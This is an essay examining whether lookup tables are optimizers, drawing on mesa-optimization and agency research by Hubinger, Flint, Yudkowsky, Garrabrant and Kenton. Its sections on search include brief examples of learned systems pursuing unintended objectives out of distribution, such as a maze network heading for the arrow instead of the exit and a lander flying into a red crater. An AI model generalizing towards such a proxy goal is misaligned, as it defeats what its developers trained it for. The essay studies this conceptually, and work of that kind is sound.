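A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but according to Hubinger and colleagues it is not an optimizer, because it runs no optimization algorithm. Its designer did the optimizing, by searching through possible shapes for one that would hold water in.

They took the example from Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, which credits it to the AI researcher Abram Demski. Filan was arguing against the idea that a system optimizes a quantity if that quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were missing or acted randomly. The cap meets this condition because without it the water would spill or evaporate.

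Filan concedes that the cap is not a decisive counterexample. Someone could add the condition that a thing is an optimizer only if calling it one is the simplest way to describe it, and it is simpler to describe a cap as a rigid object of a certain shape. So he gives a second example, his liver, which is hard to describe simply. Without it he would die and earn nothing, and it is difficult to think of anything else it could do that would make him much richer. But it seems wrong to say that his liver is optimizing his bank balance.

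Filan wanted a definition that someone could check by reading a program's source code. A test that involves running the program comes too late if the goal is to avoid running a dangerous optimizer by accident. In a later review of his post, he wrote that as far as he knew, nobody had developed such a definition.

The bottle cap is weaker evidence about tables than it may seem, because it has no sensors and does the same thing whatever happens, whereas a table agent can respond differently to every history. The example shows that serving a purpose well is not enough to make something an optimizer, but it leaves open whether an optimizer must also search. One reader of Filan's post imagined a super-intelligent bottle cap, with manufacturing arms, that was determined to stay on its bottle, and suggested that it differs from an ordinary cap in how many circumstances it can cope with. This behavioural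 account distinguishes the two caps as well as an account based on search does.

Many systems also fall between a bottle cap and a chess program. Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) distinguishes two kinds of optimization. In selection, a process constructs candidates, gets feedback on how good each one is, and outputs one of them. In control, a process gets only one path through the world and has to steer as it goes, like a heat-seeking missile. A missile that tracks its target with a simple model and sets its course by a formula has a goal and a model but does no search. It would fail the 2019 definition, which covers selection but not control. A table agent is also a controller. Demski does not think the definition is wrong, but suspects that systems become agent-like at some point before they start to search.

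### What search predicts

The best argument for looking inside a system is that it helps predict what the system will do. Hubinger made this argument to Filan on the podcast AXRP (2021). Suppose one network searches for actions that serve an objective, another relies on a collection of heuristics, and both produce the same results throughout training. Nobody can distinguish the two networks by those results, but they may behave very differently in situations that training did not include.

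In Hubinger's example, developers train a network on small mazes with a green arrow always at the exit, then give it larger mazes with the arrow somewhere in the middle. The network may get lost, perhaps because it had learned tricks that work only in small mazes. If it has learned to find its way through mazes in general, it may go to the exit or, just as competently, to the arrow. Its performance on the small mazes is compatible with all three outcomes. Someone who could see that the network plans routes, and what it plans them towards, would know which outcome to expect.

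A definition based on internal structure also makes it possible to ask when training will produce a searching network. Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model. An environment contains $N$ situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. They measure optimization in bits, where one bit is enough to cut the set of possibilities in half. Training supplies $P$ bits in total. If all of it goes into tuning the network's responses, each situation gets $P/N$. Alternatively, training can spend $f(x)$ bits on building a network that does $x$ bits of searching in whatever situation it meets. Each situation then gets

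$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

This is more than $P/N$ whenever $N > f(x)/x$. Suppose, with invented figures, that training supplies 1,000 bits and that building a network that can do 20 bits of search uses 600 of them. With 10 situations, tuning alone gives each one 100 bits, while the searching network gives 60. With 100 situations, tuning alone gives 10 bits and the searching network gives 24. The two are equal at 30 situations. A table relies on tuning alone, so it does worse as the environment becomes more varied.

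The formula ignores the computation and memory needed to run the search, though. *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* (2022) points out that these resources could have gone into running a better policy. It argues that training does not favour short programs nearly strongly enough to outweigh this disadvantage.

A system that does no search can still cause harm, so an inspector who finds no search cannot conclude that the system is safe. In *Malign generalization without internal search*, Barnett imagines a lunar lander trained in a world where every landing pad is red. If red ground is to the left, the lander fires its left thruster at 45% and its right one at 50%. If red ground is to the right, it does the reverse, and if red ground is directly below, it fires both at 35%. These rules are in effect a table with three rows. If the landing pad is blue and a crater is red, the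 lander will fly competently into the crater.

Barnett thinks more capable agents could have the same design, with some rows calling elaborate subroutines such as one that computes the fastest route to Paris. Hubinger replied that this is just optimization with an objective that changes from case to case. Barnett answered that anyone can attribute an objective to any agent this way, since even a calculator "maximizes" the probability of printing whatever it prints. Barnett seems right about the three-row lander, which never compares one option with another. Hubinger's reply works better for the larger agent, because a route planner does search, even if a table determines when it runs.

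Hubinger still suspects that only search could make a system robust enough to be seriously dangerous, but is unsure. "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) assumes that search is enough to give a system coherent objectives, but says in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient. So finding that a system searches is good evidence about how it will handle new cases, and much stronger evidence than finding that it doesn't.

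### Searching keys and searching answers

An obvious objection is that a lookup table does search. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* describes the lookup as a search through the list of entries. The walker's program, for example, might go down its 24 rows until it finds the current cell. It would then be searching a space of rows, each containing a possible move, for the one that scores highest on a test of whether it matches the current cell. That seems to satisfy the definition if the definition is read literally.

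The difference lies in what the program scores. Let $d(k, x)$ be 0 if the key $k$ matches the case $x$ and 1 if it does not, and let $a(k)$ be the answer stored with that key. The table program and a direct optimizer then calculate

$$\text{table: } a(k^*), \quad k^* \in \arg\min_k d(k, x) \qquad\qquad \text{direct: } y^* \in \arg\min_y f(y; x)$$

The table's search doesn't use the stored answer $a(k)$. If someone reversed every arrow in the grid, the program would find the same rows in the same order and send the walker the wrong way. A direct optimizer scores the answers, so it would reject a bad one added to its candidates. This scoring fits Demski's description of selection, in which the process gets feedback on the quality of each candidate.

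A defender of the definition can therefore agree that the table program searches for a matching key, but this makes it at most an optimizer of matching, not of short paths. The program also doesn't need to search for the key. If a programmer numbers the cells and stores each arrow at the memory address with the same number, the program can read the right arrow without examining any others.

Block's string-searcher is a slightly harder case because it gathers many candidate replies, but it picks one at random without comparing their quality.

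### Cases in between

Some programs have neither stored answers nor skill. A reader of *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* asked about a program that can check an answer but has no method for finding one except trying every possible answer in turn. A walker's program could do this by listing every sequence of one move, then every sequence of two moves, and so on, until one reached the goal. From the bottom left corner, it might have to try as many as 87,380 sequences, whereas the ordinary search program visits 25 cells. It is still an optimizer by the 2019 definition, since it generates candidates and tests them against a goal. Demski treats checking every option as the extreme case of selection, possible when evaluation takes very little computation. Such a program would hardly meet Block's condition of "richness", so a system can clearly be an optimizer and still be a poor candidate for intelligence.

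A program that plays chess from a tablebase still compares the stored results of its legal moves, so it seems to be an optimizer under this definition, although the computation that produced those results ended long before the game. If the table stored the chosen moves instead, the program would play identically but would no longer be an optimizer. Anyone who accepts the definition has to accept this result, which is easier if the first program counts as doing only a little optimization.

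Programs that save their results are harder to classify. Suppose the walker's search program stores each move it works out and reuses it whenever the walker returns to the same cell. Once the walker has started from every cell, the program holds 24 arrows and never needs to search this grid again. If someone then deleted the search code, only the table program would remain, and the walker would behave the same way. It is hard to say when the program stopped being an optimizer.

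People also work out plans and carry them out later. When Filan asked about this in the AXRP interview, Hubinger said that searching before every action would be hopelessly inefficient, and that people still search when they choose strategies. Filan took this to imply that someone who makes a plan for the year remains an optimizer while carrying it out. It is natural to say this about people, who can plan again if something goes wrong. The caching program can also search again if it meets a cell it has not stored, as long as it still has its search code.

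But if past searching is enough, whether a program counts as an optimizer depends on where the system begins and ends. A program that runs the sweep at startup and fills in its own arrows would count for as long as it ran, while a program with the same arrows would not count if another computer had run the sweep. It is more consistent to apply the definition to stretches of time, so that the caching program is an optimizer only while it compares candidates.

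Finally, a search can be written without a loop. A programmer can unroll a loop by writing out a separate copy of its instructions for each repetition. For the grid, unrolling the search could give a circuit that takes the positions of the walker and the goal as inputs. Its first layer marks the cells next to the goal with a 1, the second marks their unmarked neighbours with a 2, and so on for eight layers, which is enough to reach every cell. A last layer compares the numbers around the walker and outputs the direction of the smallest. The circuit performs the same steps as a looping program that sweeps outward from the goal, so it would be odd to say that only the looping program searches.

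Suppose the goal is always in the top right corner. The numbers are then the same every time, and an engineer can replace the first layer with its fixed results, then the second, and so on. After all eight, the circuit holds a stored number for each cell and still compares the cells next to the walker, much as the tablebase program compares positions. If the engineer stores the results of those comparisons as well, only the 24 arrows are left. None of these replacements changes the circuit's outputs. Hubinger and colleagues offer a speculative conjecture, consistent with this example, that the smallest circuit that solves a problem, or the one with the fewest layers, cannot be a mesa-optimizer. To prove it, someone would first need a precise rule for which circuits search.

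### Whether search needs iteration

A feed-forward neural network is also a fixed circuit. One run from input to output is called a forward pass, and a language model normally makes one for each token (a word or part of a word) it produces. In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, Millidge argues that direct optimizers typically need "substantial iteration and search". He thought it would be quite hard for a powerful optimizer to form inside a forward pass, because the pass has a fixed length and no loops. He was uncertain about this and expected that larger networks or new designs might change it.

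In the discussion under Millidge's post, one reader called this too confident. The reader argued that the idea that optimizers need iteration comes mostly from familiar graph-search algorithms, and that nobody really knows what a direct optimizer requires. Some of the vast number of possible feed-forward networks may be direct optimizers, in this reader's view. The reader added that language models imitate goal-directed people well, which suggests that they do something close to search internally. Another reader replied that training on such a scale could have produced heuristics that look goal-directed without any search. A third thought that, leaving aside very deep networks, real deliberation probably does need some kind of iteration.

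The argument from imitation is the weakest of these, because a large enough table could imitate people just as well. But the first reader is right that search does not require a loop, as the unrolled circuit shows. It does not always require many steps in sequence either, since a wide enough circuit could score a thousand candidates in parallel and output the best.

A fixed circuit cannot keep searching for as long as a problem requires. Kees and janus note in *Searching for Search* (2022) that the number of layers in a transformer, the design behind most language models, strictly limits how many steps it can take in sequence. Its layers also don't share weights, so if a search evaluates candidates at five stages, training has to build the evaluator five times. Millidge's claim is therefore more convincing about how much search fits into one pass, and how easily training will find it, than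 about whether any search can happen there. Researchers have since looked directly for such search in a chess-playing network, as Erik Jenner explains in AXRP's *38.3* (2024).

The limit also applies only to a single pass. Millidge points out that a language model writes tokens and then reads them back in later passes. He regards chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, as a very basic form of direct optimization. Developers can also put the search outside the network by having a model generate many replies and keeping the one that a separate scoring model rates highest. The network and the scoring model together are then clearly an optimizer, even though the network alone might not be.

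### A sharp line or a matter of degree

Hubinger and colleagues say there is "no general and precise definition" of an optimizer, and later attempts to sharpen theirs have had trouble defining "search". Kees and janus note that people rarely list complete answers and score them. A chess player, for example, may first look for threats, which any good plan has to deal with but which are not themselves possible moves. In *Searching for Searching for Search* (2024), Hudson tried to write a definition that covered every kind of search and concluded that the result was too broad to help anyone find search in a network. Hudson suggests looking instead for smaller steps, such as generating, evaluating or eliminating options.

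The requirement that the objective be "explicitly represented" is also imprecise. Filan described to Hubinger a badly written maze program in which a variable called "my_utility" holds the length of a path and one called "my_maximizer" minimizes. The program finds the shortest path, although its labels suggest that it looks for the longest. Hubinger answered that the real objective is the one the program uses, regardless of the labels. But then someone has to interpret the program to find its objective, even for the walker's search program. That program stores the goal's location but contains no statement that short paths are better. It finds the shortest path only because it visits nearer cells first.

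DragonGod's *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"* places direct and amortized optimization at the two ends of a spectrum, with many systems in between, such as planners that start from a learned policy. A spectrum describes these intermediate systems better than a single dividing line does, because a system can score more or fewer candidates while it runs, and it can calculate the scores afresh or look them up. A pure lookup table is at one end of the spectrum. It goes straight to a stored answer without comparing any candidates, so on this view it is not an optimizer to any degree, however good its answers are.

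## The view that steering outcomes is enough

A table of stored moves will beat a chess player in a lost endgame as surely as a searching engine would. Some researchers therefore define optimization by what a system brings about, regardless of its inner workings. This behavioural account resembles the neo-Turing Test conception of intelligence, since both depend on what a system does and would do.

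### Reaching a target despite disturbances

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target states from anywhere in a larger set of starting states, the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it on the way.

One of Flint's examples of an optimizing system is a program that finds the square root of 2 by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, the program may take longer, but it will reach the same answer. Similarly, if someone removes a wall overnight from a house under construction, the builders put it back in the morning. Billiard balls eventually come to rest, but they don't qualify as an optimizing system because a nudge changes where they stop.

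The grid, the walker and the table of 24 arrows together meet this definition. The walker reaches the goal from any of the 25 cells, and if someone moves it to another cell partway, it follows the arrows from there. A program that stores only a list of eight moves, four to the right and then four up, also brings the walker from the bottom left corner to the goal, and like the table, it does not search. But if someone pushes the walker one cell to the left after its fourth step, the remaining moves take it to the cell beside the goal, while the table would still lead it to the goal.

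A printed table of square roots does not seem to be an optimizing system, because it has no ongoing process that could recover from a disturbance. Similarly, Flint counts a neural network that recognizes faces in a single pass as an AI system but not as an optimizing system.

Filan's bottle cap also doesn't meet Flint's definition of an optimizer. The water starts inside the bottle and stays there, so the target set is no smaller than the basin, and a drop that gets out has no tendency to go back in. The definition therefore excludes the cap without requiring optimizers to search.

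### Optimization power in bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a way to measure how much optimization has taken place in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It requires a ranking of outcomes from worst to best and a probability for each outcome if no optimization were going on. The power behind an outcome $x$ is then

$$\text{OP}(x) = \log_2 \frac{1}{P(\text{an outcome at least as good as } x)}$$

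MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel explain in *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) that getting the second best of eight equally likely outcomes counts as 2 bits of optimization, because two of the eight outcomes are at least that good.

On the grid, the best outcome is the walker reaching the goal. A cell picked at random is the goal one time in 25, so reaching it scores log<sub>2</sub>(25), or about 4.6 bits. The table program and the search program both get this score because the formula does not depend on how the walker got there.

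One reader of Yudkowsky's post thought this seemed to imply something odd, that playing checkers no longer required optimization power because a program could by then play it provably correctly. Another reader objected that having a solution does not mean that producing it took no optimization. A third distinguished power, which anyone can observe from outside, from effort, which depends on the particular search. In these terms, a good table has plenty of power but requires almost no effort when it runs. Much of the disagreement about tables is over whether "optimization" should mean power or effort.

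Yudkowsky distinguishes optimization power from intelligence, which he defines as "efficient cross-domain optimization". A chess tablebase could therefore have many bits of optimization power in the endgames it covers but little or no intelligence.

### Treating a table as if it had goals

Dennett described two ways to predict what a system will do. One is to work from the laws of physics and what the system is made of, which he called the physical stance. The other, the intentional stance, is to treat the system as a rational agent and ask what it would do given its beliefs and desires. Which stance works better depends on the system. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, point out that "it wants to reach the ground" does not explain why a thrown stone follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because a description of its mechanism ("heat when the room is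 too cold") and a description of its goal ("keep the room near the set temperature") are about equally simple.

The third example, the policy network in the Go program AlphaGo, is closer to a table. The network could play at a high level without any tree search. A mechanical description of it would be mostly a long list of weights, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a lot. The intentional stance is useful for a chess tablebase for the same reason.

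Orseau and colleagues turned this comparison into a calculation. Let $G$ be the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over many goal-seeking hypotheses, and $D$ its probability averaged over many mechanical ones. If both kinds of hypothesis start out equally likely, then

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{G}{G + D}$$

They tried the test on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each mechanical hypothesis was itself a 24-row table that gave a move for each combination of the triangle's last move and what was in front of it. Each goal-seeking hypothesis was that the triangle was heading for a particular balloon but sometimes made mistakes. When the triangle ran in circles, the evidence strongly favoured the mechanical hypotheses. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the evidence favoured the goal-seeking ones by about 940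 to 1. The evidence also favoured them when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, though 36 would have been enough.

The experimenters chose the triangle's moves, so the triangle contained neither a planner nor a table. The test compares descriptions of behaviour and is not meant to detect what produced the behaviour.

A simplified version of the test, applied to the five-by-five grid, compares two hypotheses. The mechanical hypothesis is that every cell has an arrow, which is equally likely to point in any of the four directions. The goal-seeking hypothesis is that one of the 25 cells, each equally likely, is the goal and the walker always takes a shortest route to it, choosing at random when two moves are equally good. The table program takes the walker from the bottom left corner to the goal by moving it right four times and then up four times. Under the mechanical hypothesis,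 the probability of this trip is $(1/4)^8$, or 1 in 65,536. Under the goal-seeking hypothesis, it is $1/25 \times (1/2)^4$, or 1 in 400, because two moves were equally good at each of the first four steps. The test therefore favours goal-seeking by about 164 to 1, although the walker is following a table.

If the walker makes the same trip again, the mechanical hypothesis predicts every step, because the arrows haven't changed. The goal-seeking hypothesis gives the second trip a probability of 1 in 16, because a walker that chose at random would often have gone up earlier. The odds for goal-seeking drop to about 10 to 1, and after a third identical trip they favour the table. This result depends on which hypotheses the observer includes, since adding one about a goal-seeker that prefers going right could reverse it.

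Orseau and colleagues accept this and call the probability subjective. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) goes further and questions whether anyone can separate agents from non-agents this way even in principle, since there are generally many ways to interpret one system as an agent. The evidence that the test works is also limited. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that the test's inventors tried it only in small gridworlds.

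Yudkowsky also makes the usefulness of the intentional stance depend on the observer. If a coin always comes up heads, saying that it wants to adds nothing. Talk of goals is useful when an observer can predict the result but not the steps. A player facing a tablebase can do only that, but someone with a copy of the table can look up every move in advance. So the intentional stance may be right for the player and unnecessary for the person with the copy.

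### The argument from effects

The best argument for the behavioural account starts from why people care about optimizers. *Defining optimization*, a wiki page by the research group Dovetail, traces the danger of powerful AI to its ability to strongly optimize its environment. If a lookup table and a searching program have exactly the same policy, anyone who would lose to one would lose to the other, and the same countermoves would work against both. If only the searching program counts as an optimizer, people will need another word for the kind of opponent they face in both cases.

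Hubinger would reply that knowing whether a system searches helps predict what it will do in new situations. A behaviourist can agree, but a policy covers every possible history, so two systems with the same policy also do the same thing in new situations. Internal structure is good evidence about behaviour that nobody has observed yet, but that doesn't make it part of the definition.

In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024), Altair distinguishes agent behaviour from agent structure. Something shows agent behaviour if its presence steers events away from their default course towards a specific target. It has agent structure if it contains a model of the world, a way of planning and a representation of its values. Any policy that performs well could have a table version, so a table can have the behaviour without the structure. Altair asks under which conditions the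 behaviour does imply the structure.

The argument from effects strongly supports calling the table an optimizer, but it gives much less support for calling the table intelligent. Block already granted that his machine could have all the effects of an intelligent speaker.

### Corrupting the arrows

A critic might say that the table withstands disturbances only because nobody has changed the table itself. If someone reverses the arrow in the cell just below the goal, a walker starting anywhere in the lower four rows gets stuck stepping back and forth between that cell and the one below it. This shrinks the basin from 25 cells to 5.

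This is a fair disturbance, but search programs are vulnerable to it too. If someone changes the goal's location in the search program's memory, the walker goes to the wrong cell from every starting cell. Flint makes the same point about a robot whose job is to move a ball to the bottom of a valley. Flipping a single bit in its code could disable the robot, and reversing the sign of a few calculations could make it carry the ball to the highest point.

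The two programs differ in what they can repair. The search program starts a new search before every step, so an error in its temporary notes can cause at most one bad move. The table program never recalculates an arrow, so a corrupted arrow stays wrong. However, a programmer could store three copies of each arrow and have the program follow the majority, so that no single change would matter. A tree is similarly protected by the copy of its DNA in every cell. Extra copies protect the table from corruption without any search, so surviving corruption does not distinguish searchers from tables either.

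### Where the system ends

Flint's definition applies to a whole physical system, so whether something counts as an optimizing system depends on what the system includes. The 24 arrows alone don't count, because they just sit in memory. The arrows, the walker and the grid together do. If the system also includes the program that fills in the arrows, and that program runs before every trip, the system can recover from a corrupted table.

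Flint takes this as a reason to stop asking which part is the optimizer. Filan had asked whether his liver was optimizing his bank balance. Flint replies that a person trying to earn money, together with the economy, is an optimizing system. But asking whether the liver does the optimizing is, for Flint, like asking whether a planet or its star does the orbiting, so questions of the form "is X an optimizer?" do not always have answers.

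Under Flint's definition, strictly speaking, the walker, grid and table together count as an optimizing system, but the table does not count as an optimizer. Flint also says, though, that some systems divide fairly clearly into a part that optimizes and a part that it acts on, such as a robot and the vase it is moving. The table and the walker seem to divide this way, because moving the walker leaves the arrows as they were, while changing the arrows changes where the walker goes. It is then reasonable to call the table, together with the program that reads it, the part that optimizes.

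Demski, discussing his own post *Meaning and Agency* (2023), reads Flint as suggesting that we could find the optimizing part by looking for a region where tiny changes stop the whole system from reaching its target. The arrow below the goal fits this description, but so does the walker's battery cable. Sensitivity to small changes can narrow down the candidates, but it can't distinguish the table from the cable.

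### Choosing the baseline

Yudkowsky's measure needs a baseline, meaning the probabilities of the outcomes without optimization, though it doesn't need a boundary in this sense. The figure of 4.6 bits assumes that the walker would otherwise be equally likely to be in any cell. If it would instead have taken eight random steps from the bottom left corner, only 70 of the 65,536 possible sequences would end at the goal, so getting there would count as about 9.9 bits. If the baseline were a random walk with unlimited time that stopped at the goal, the walker would be certain to get there, and its arrival would count as zero bits.

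Demski argues that there may be no general recipe for choosing the baseline. In Yudkowsky's example, a friend drives a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor doesn't know. The visitor can't predict the turns but can predict that the drive will end at the airport. To measure the friend's optimization power, the visitor has to imagine the friend turning at random, which means ignoring the friend's competence while keeping all other knowledge of the city. Demski suspects that any exact procedure for this would already have to detect agents, and so couldn't be used to explain what an agent is.

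Readers of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* raised related problems. One imagined two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. The buttons are equally easy to press, but pressing the first scores far higher on the measure of optimization. This reader thought the entire problem was finding the right baseline. Another objected that the more someone knows about how a program works, the less its results will surprise them, so nothing would be an optimizer to someone who knew everything.

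Altair replied that the measure is how surprising the outcome would be to someone who believed no optimizer was present. A person who knows how the program works can still use this measure. Altair also said that the bits measure only how much optimization is happening, much as length measures an object without defining what an object is. Altair defines optimization as the movement of a system's state up an ordering.

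This answers the worry about knowledge better than the worry about choosing a baseline, since the surprise still depends on what would have happened otherwise. But the choice of baseline matters little when comparing a table with a searcher. As long as the baseline leaves out both programs, they get the same score for the same result, whether the baseline makes that score 4.6 bits or 9.9.

### Balls in valleys

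A ball placed anywhere in a valley rolls to the bottom, and rolls back if pushed. This makes it part of an optimizing system by Flint's definition. If a system this simple qualifies, the fact that a lookup table also qualifies may not mean much.

Flint accepts this result and treats optimization as a matter of degree. A barrier on the slope will stop the ball, but a robot whose job is to get the ball to the bottom can lift it over the barrier, so the valley with the robot is a stronger optimizing system. Dovetail also accepts that such simple systems are optimizers, but considers agents the more interesting class. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) similarly argues that thermostats are worth studying even if they lack something that true agents have.

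Tables can fall almost anywhere on this scale. The 24 arrows are nearer to the ball, because the walker will keep walking into a wall placed in its way. A table agent could have rows for histories in which a step failed, and those rows could take it around the wall. With enough such rows, it would cope with as many obstacles as the robot.

A reviewer of Flint's essay thought that degrees of robustness were not enough. If every system that settles into a stable state counts as an optimizer, then the study of dangerous optimizers has to cover pandemics and runaway global warming as well as AI, and these need very different solutions. The reviewer proposed that agency is optimization plus learning, meaning that an agent can steer many different worlds towards an outcome without knowing beforehand which one it is in.

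This stricter behavioural standard rules out the ball and the 24 arrows, but not every table. A table agent can reproduce the behaviour of an agent that learns if its early rows list actions that test which world it is in and its later rows list the best action for each result. A large enough table can therefore meet the standard if it has the right rows for every world in which it might have to act.

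## The view that a table's origin decides

A table that can steer many different worlds towards one outcome needs a good row for every history that might occur. It is very unlikely to have all those rows by luck, so some researchers ask where they came from. The historical account is about what actually produced the table, while the causal-origin account is about whether the table would have been different if its actions had had different consequences.

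How a table was produced and whether it depends on what its actions achieve are separate questions, and their answers can differ. Suppose an engineer fills in the grid table by tossing coins, and every arrow happens to be good. A colleague tests the table and would have replaced it if the walker had gone astray. On the historical account the table is an accident, because luck produced every arrow. But the table in use does depend on what its actions achieve, because it would have failed the colleague's test if the same moves had led somewhere else.

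### Tracing a good table to its source

Each of the grid's 24 cells can hold any of four arrows, which makes $4^{24} = 2^{48}$ possible tables, or about 281 trillion. A table gives a shortest route from every cell only if its arrows point right in the four cells to the left of the goal, up in the four cells below it, and either right or up in the remaining 16. That leaves $2^{16}$ perfect tables, so choosing arrows at random would produce one about once in $2^{32}$, or 4.3 billion, attempts. By Yudkowsky's measure, a perfect table therefore represents 32 bits of optimization, which came from the program that swept outward from the goal.

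Yudkowsky's *GAZP vs. GLUT* (2008) turns this kind of accounting into a method called Follow-The-Improbability. He modelled it on a game that the physicist Richard Feynman played with his father. The game traces a toy's motion back to its wound spring, then to the boy who wound it, the food that gave him energy, and the sunshine that made the food grow. Yudkowsky similarly asks where the improbability of an improbable success came from.

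Yudkowsky's argument was about consciousness. A "GLUT" is a giant lookup table, here one that stores a human brain's output for every possible sensory input. A body controlled by this table would write philosophy papers about consciousness, though the program in its skull only retrieves entries. Such a body looks like what philosophers call a zombie, which behaves just like a person but is not conscious. "GAZP" stands for the Generalized Anti-Zombie Principle, his claim that anyone who traces talk about consciousness back to its causes will generally find something conscious.

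The most obvious way to get such a table is to compute its entries from a complete description of a human brain. Yudkowsky argues that in that case a conscious process composed the papers, and the table only relays them, as a mobile phone relays a caller's words.

A philosopher might reply that a random device produced the table. Yudkowsky treats this as equivalent to making every possible table and picking one that matches a human brain. If something picked it by design, that something was probably conscious, and the table is still like a phone. If the philosopher insists that the right table came out by pure chance, Yudkowsky answers that the philosopher, who is conscious, has now picked out the table by specifying it.

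Picking a particular grid table out of a heap of all of them takes as much information as writing it from scratch. There are $2^{48}$ tables, so identifying one by number takes 48 bits. Writing out the table itself also takes 48 bits, two for each arrow.

A phone, like Block's two-way radio, differs from a table because someone at the other end is still solving problems. This doesn't undermine Yudkowsky's argument, which only requires that the words come from somewhere other than the table. But the difference matters for optimization, because whatever filled in a table may have stopped optimizing long ago.

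### What carries over to optimization

The same reasoning applies to optimization. A perfect grid table is improbable whether or not anything conscious helped to make it, and we can trace it back to the sweep that produced it. We can trace a chess tablebase back to software that worked backwards from checkmate.

The assumption that the source must resemble the product carries over less well to optimization. Yudkowsky supposes that only something conscious could pick out a table whose answers sound like a conscious person's. The matching claim would be that only a search could produce a table of good moves. But a program could fill in all 24 arrows without searching, by applying the rule "go right if you can, otherwise go up" to each cell.

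Something still had to supply the rule, but this takes very little selection. There are 12 rules of the form "go one way if you can, otherwise go another way", and two of them give perfect tables. A rule picked at random would work one time in six, which is about 2.6 bits of selection instead of 32. The amount of improbability to trace therefore depends on how regular the good answers are and on what the tracer assumes would have happened otherwise. The method is more convincing for a table of conversations, since nobody expects a rule that short to produce sensible replies.

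Tracing a table's origin also has no natural stopping point. A programmer wrote the sweep, teachers trained the programmer, and natural selection shaped them all. It seems reasonable to stop at the first process we reach that compared good answers with bad ones, which for the grid is the sweep, but that rule applies the structural account to the table's maker instead of the table. The historical account therefore can't identify which of a table's many causes was an optimizer without relying on another account.

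Finding an optimizer in the table's past also doesn't show that the table isn't one now. Someone who defines optimization by its effects can accept the whole history and still call the table an optimizer, because it keeps beating its opponents after its maker is gone.

### Garrabrant's conjecture

In 2019 the AI safety researcher Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. He suggested that such an architecture might have a model of the world, a goal, and a search for outputs that lead to the goal according to the model. A table has none of these. He conjectured that when a program behaves like an agent, there is an agent-like architecture in the program itself, in its causal history, or in whatever drew attention to the program.

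The causal history accounts for tables that somebody computed, and the last possibility accounts for tables found in heaps or produced by luck. For example, if all eight billion people on Earth filled in a grid table by tossing coins, about two would get a perfect one. Neither table would contain a search or come from one. But people would hear about those two tables only because somebody had checked the results and reported the perfect ones.

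Garrabrant compared the conjecture to the claim that correlation does imply causation. When two things go together, one may cause the other, a third thing may cause both, or someone may have selected the examples in which they go together. Each possibility involves causation, though not always between the two things themselves.

He did not think the question was well specified and mostly expected that no good definitions would make the answer yes. Defining agent-like behaviour as whatever only an agent-like architecture can produce makes the conjecture true but empty. Researchers have since tried to prove narrower versions.

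Living things are a difficulty for the conjecture. A bacterium swims towards food and an ant colony gathers it, though neither contains anything much like a planner. Natural selection produced both, and it has no model of the world and no explicit goal. Someone could defend the conjecture by counting any process that generates variants and keeps the more successful ones as agent-like. But then a table's agent-like behaviour would no longer be evidence that anything had ever planned.

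### Asking whether the policy would have been different

Under the causal-origin account, whether a system is an agent depends on what would have happened in different circumstances rather than on its actual history. In the most developed version, *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents, roughly, as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently.

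Kenton and colleagues contrast a firm with a rock. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. The test by Orseau and colleagues compares goal-seeking and mechanical descriptions of a system's behaviour. Kenton and colleagues object that this test considers only what the system actually does, so it might wrongly classify the rock as an agent.

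Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, which goes left or right to look for cheese. The floor is icy. With probability $p = 0.75$ the mouse ends up on the side it chose, and otherwise it slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7$$

and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.3. If an experimenter changes $q$ to 0.1, left becomes the better choice. Left is also better if $q$ stays at 0.9 and $p$ falls to 0.25, because a mouse that sets off to the left will then usually slide to the right.

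In an ordinary causal diagram of this world, the mouse's choice affects its position, and its position affects whether it gets the cheese. Kenton and colleagues add a mechanism variable for each of these three variables, which fixes how that variable depends on the ones that affect it. The mechanism for position is $p$, the mechanism for getting the cheese is $q$, and the mechanism for the choice is the mouse's decision rule. The experimenter changes $p$ or $q$, holds the other fixed, and sees whether the decision rule changes. The experimenter leaves the change in place for many trials so that the mouse can learn about it, and records what the mouse does once it has finished learning.

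In further experiments, the mouse stops adapting to the ice if the cheese is made equally easy to get from either side. This shows that it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. It still responds to changes in where the cheese is, as long as its choice can affect whether it gets any.

### The grid table before and after the sweep

Suppose someone crosses the wires in the walker's controls, so that the command "right" moves it left and "left" moves it right. If this happens before the sweep, and the sweep program has a correct map of where each command leads, the program will store "left" in the 20 cells where it would have stored "right". The table changes because the effects of the commands changed, so the sweep and the table together pass the test.

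If someone crosses the wires after the sweep, the 24 arrows don't change. The finished table then fails the test, because a walker that starts in any of the first four columns gets stuck against the left wall, and only a walker that starts in the right-hand column still reaches the goal.

A program that searches before every step would also go wrong if it kept its old map. But given the new map, it can work out the new moves itself, whereas somebody has to work them out for the table.

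Kenton and colleagues draw the same distinction for a thermostat. If someone converts a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat already on the wall will not adapt, so it is not an agent. Its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Likewise, a process that trains a policy by trial and error is an agent, but the fixed policy it produces generally is not. Kenton and colleagues take this as evidence that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

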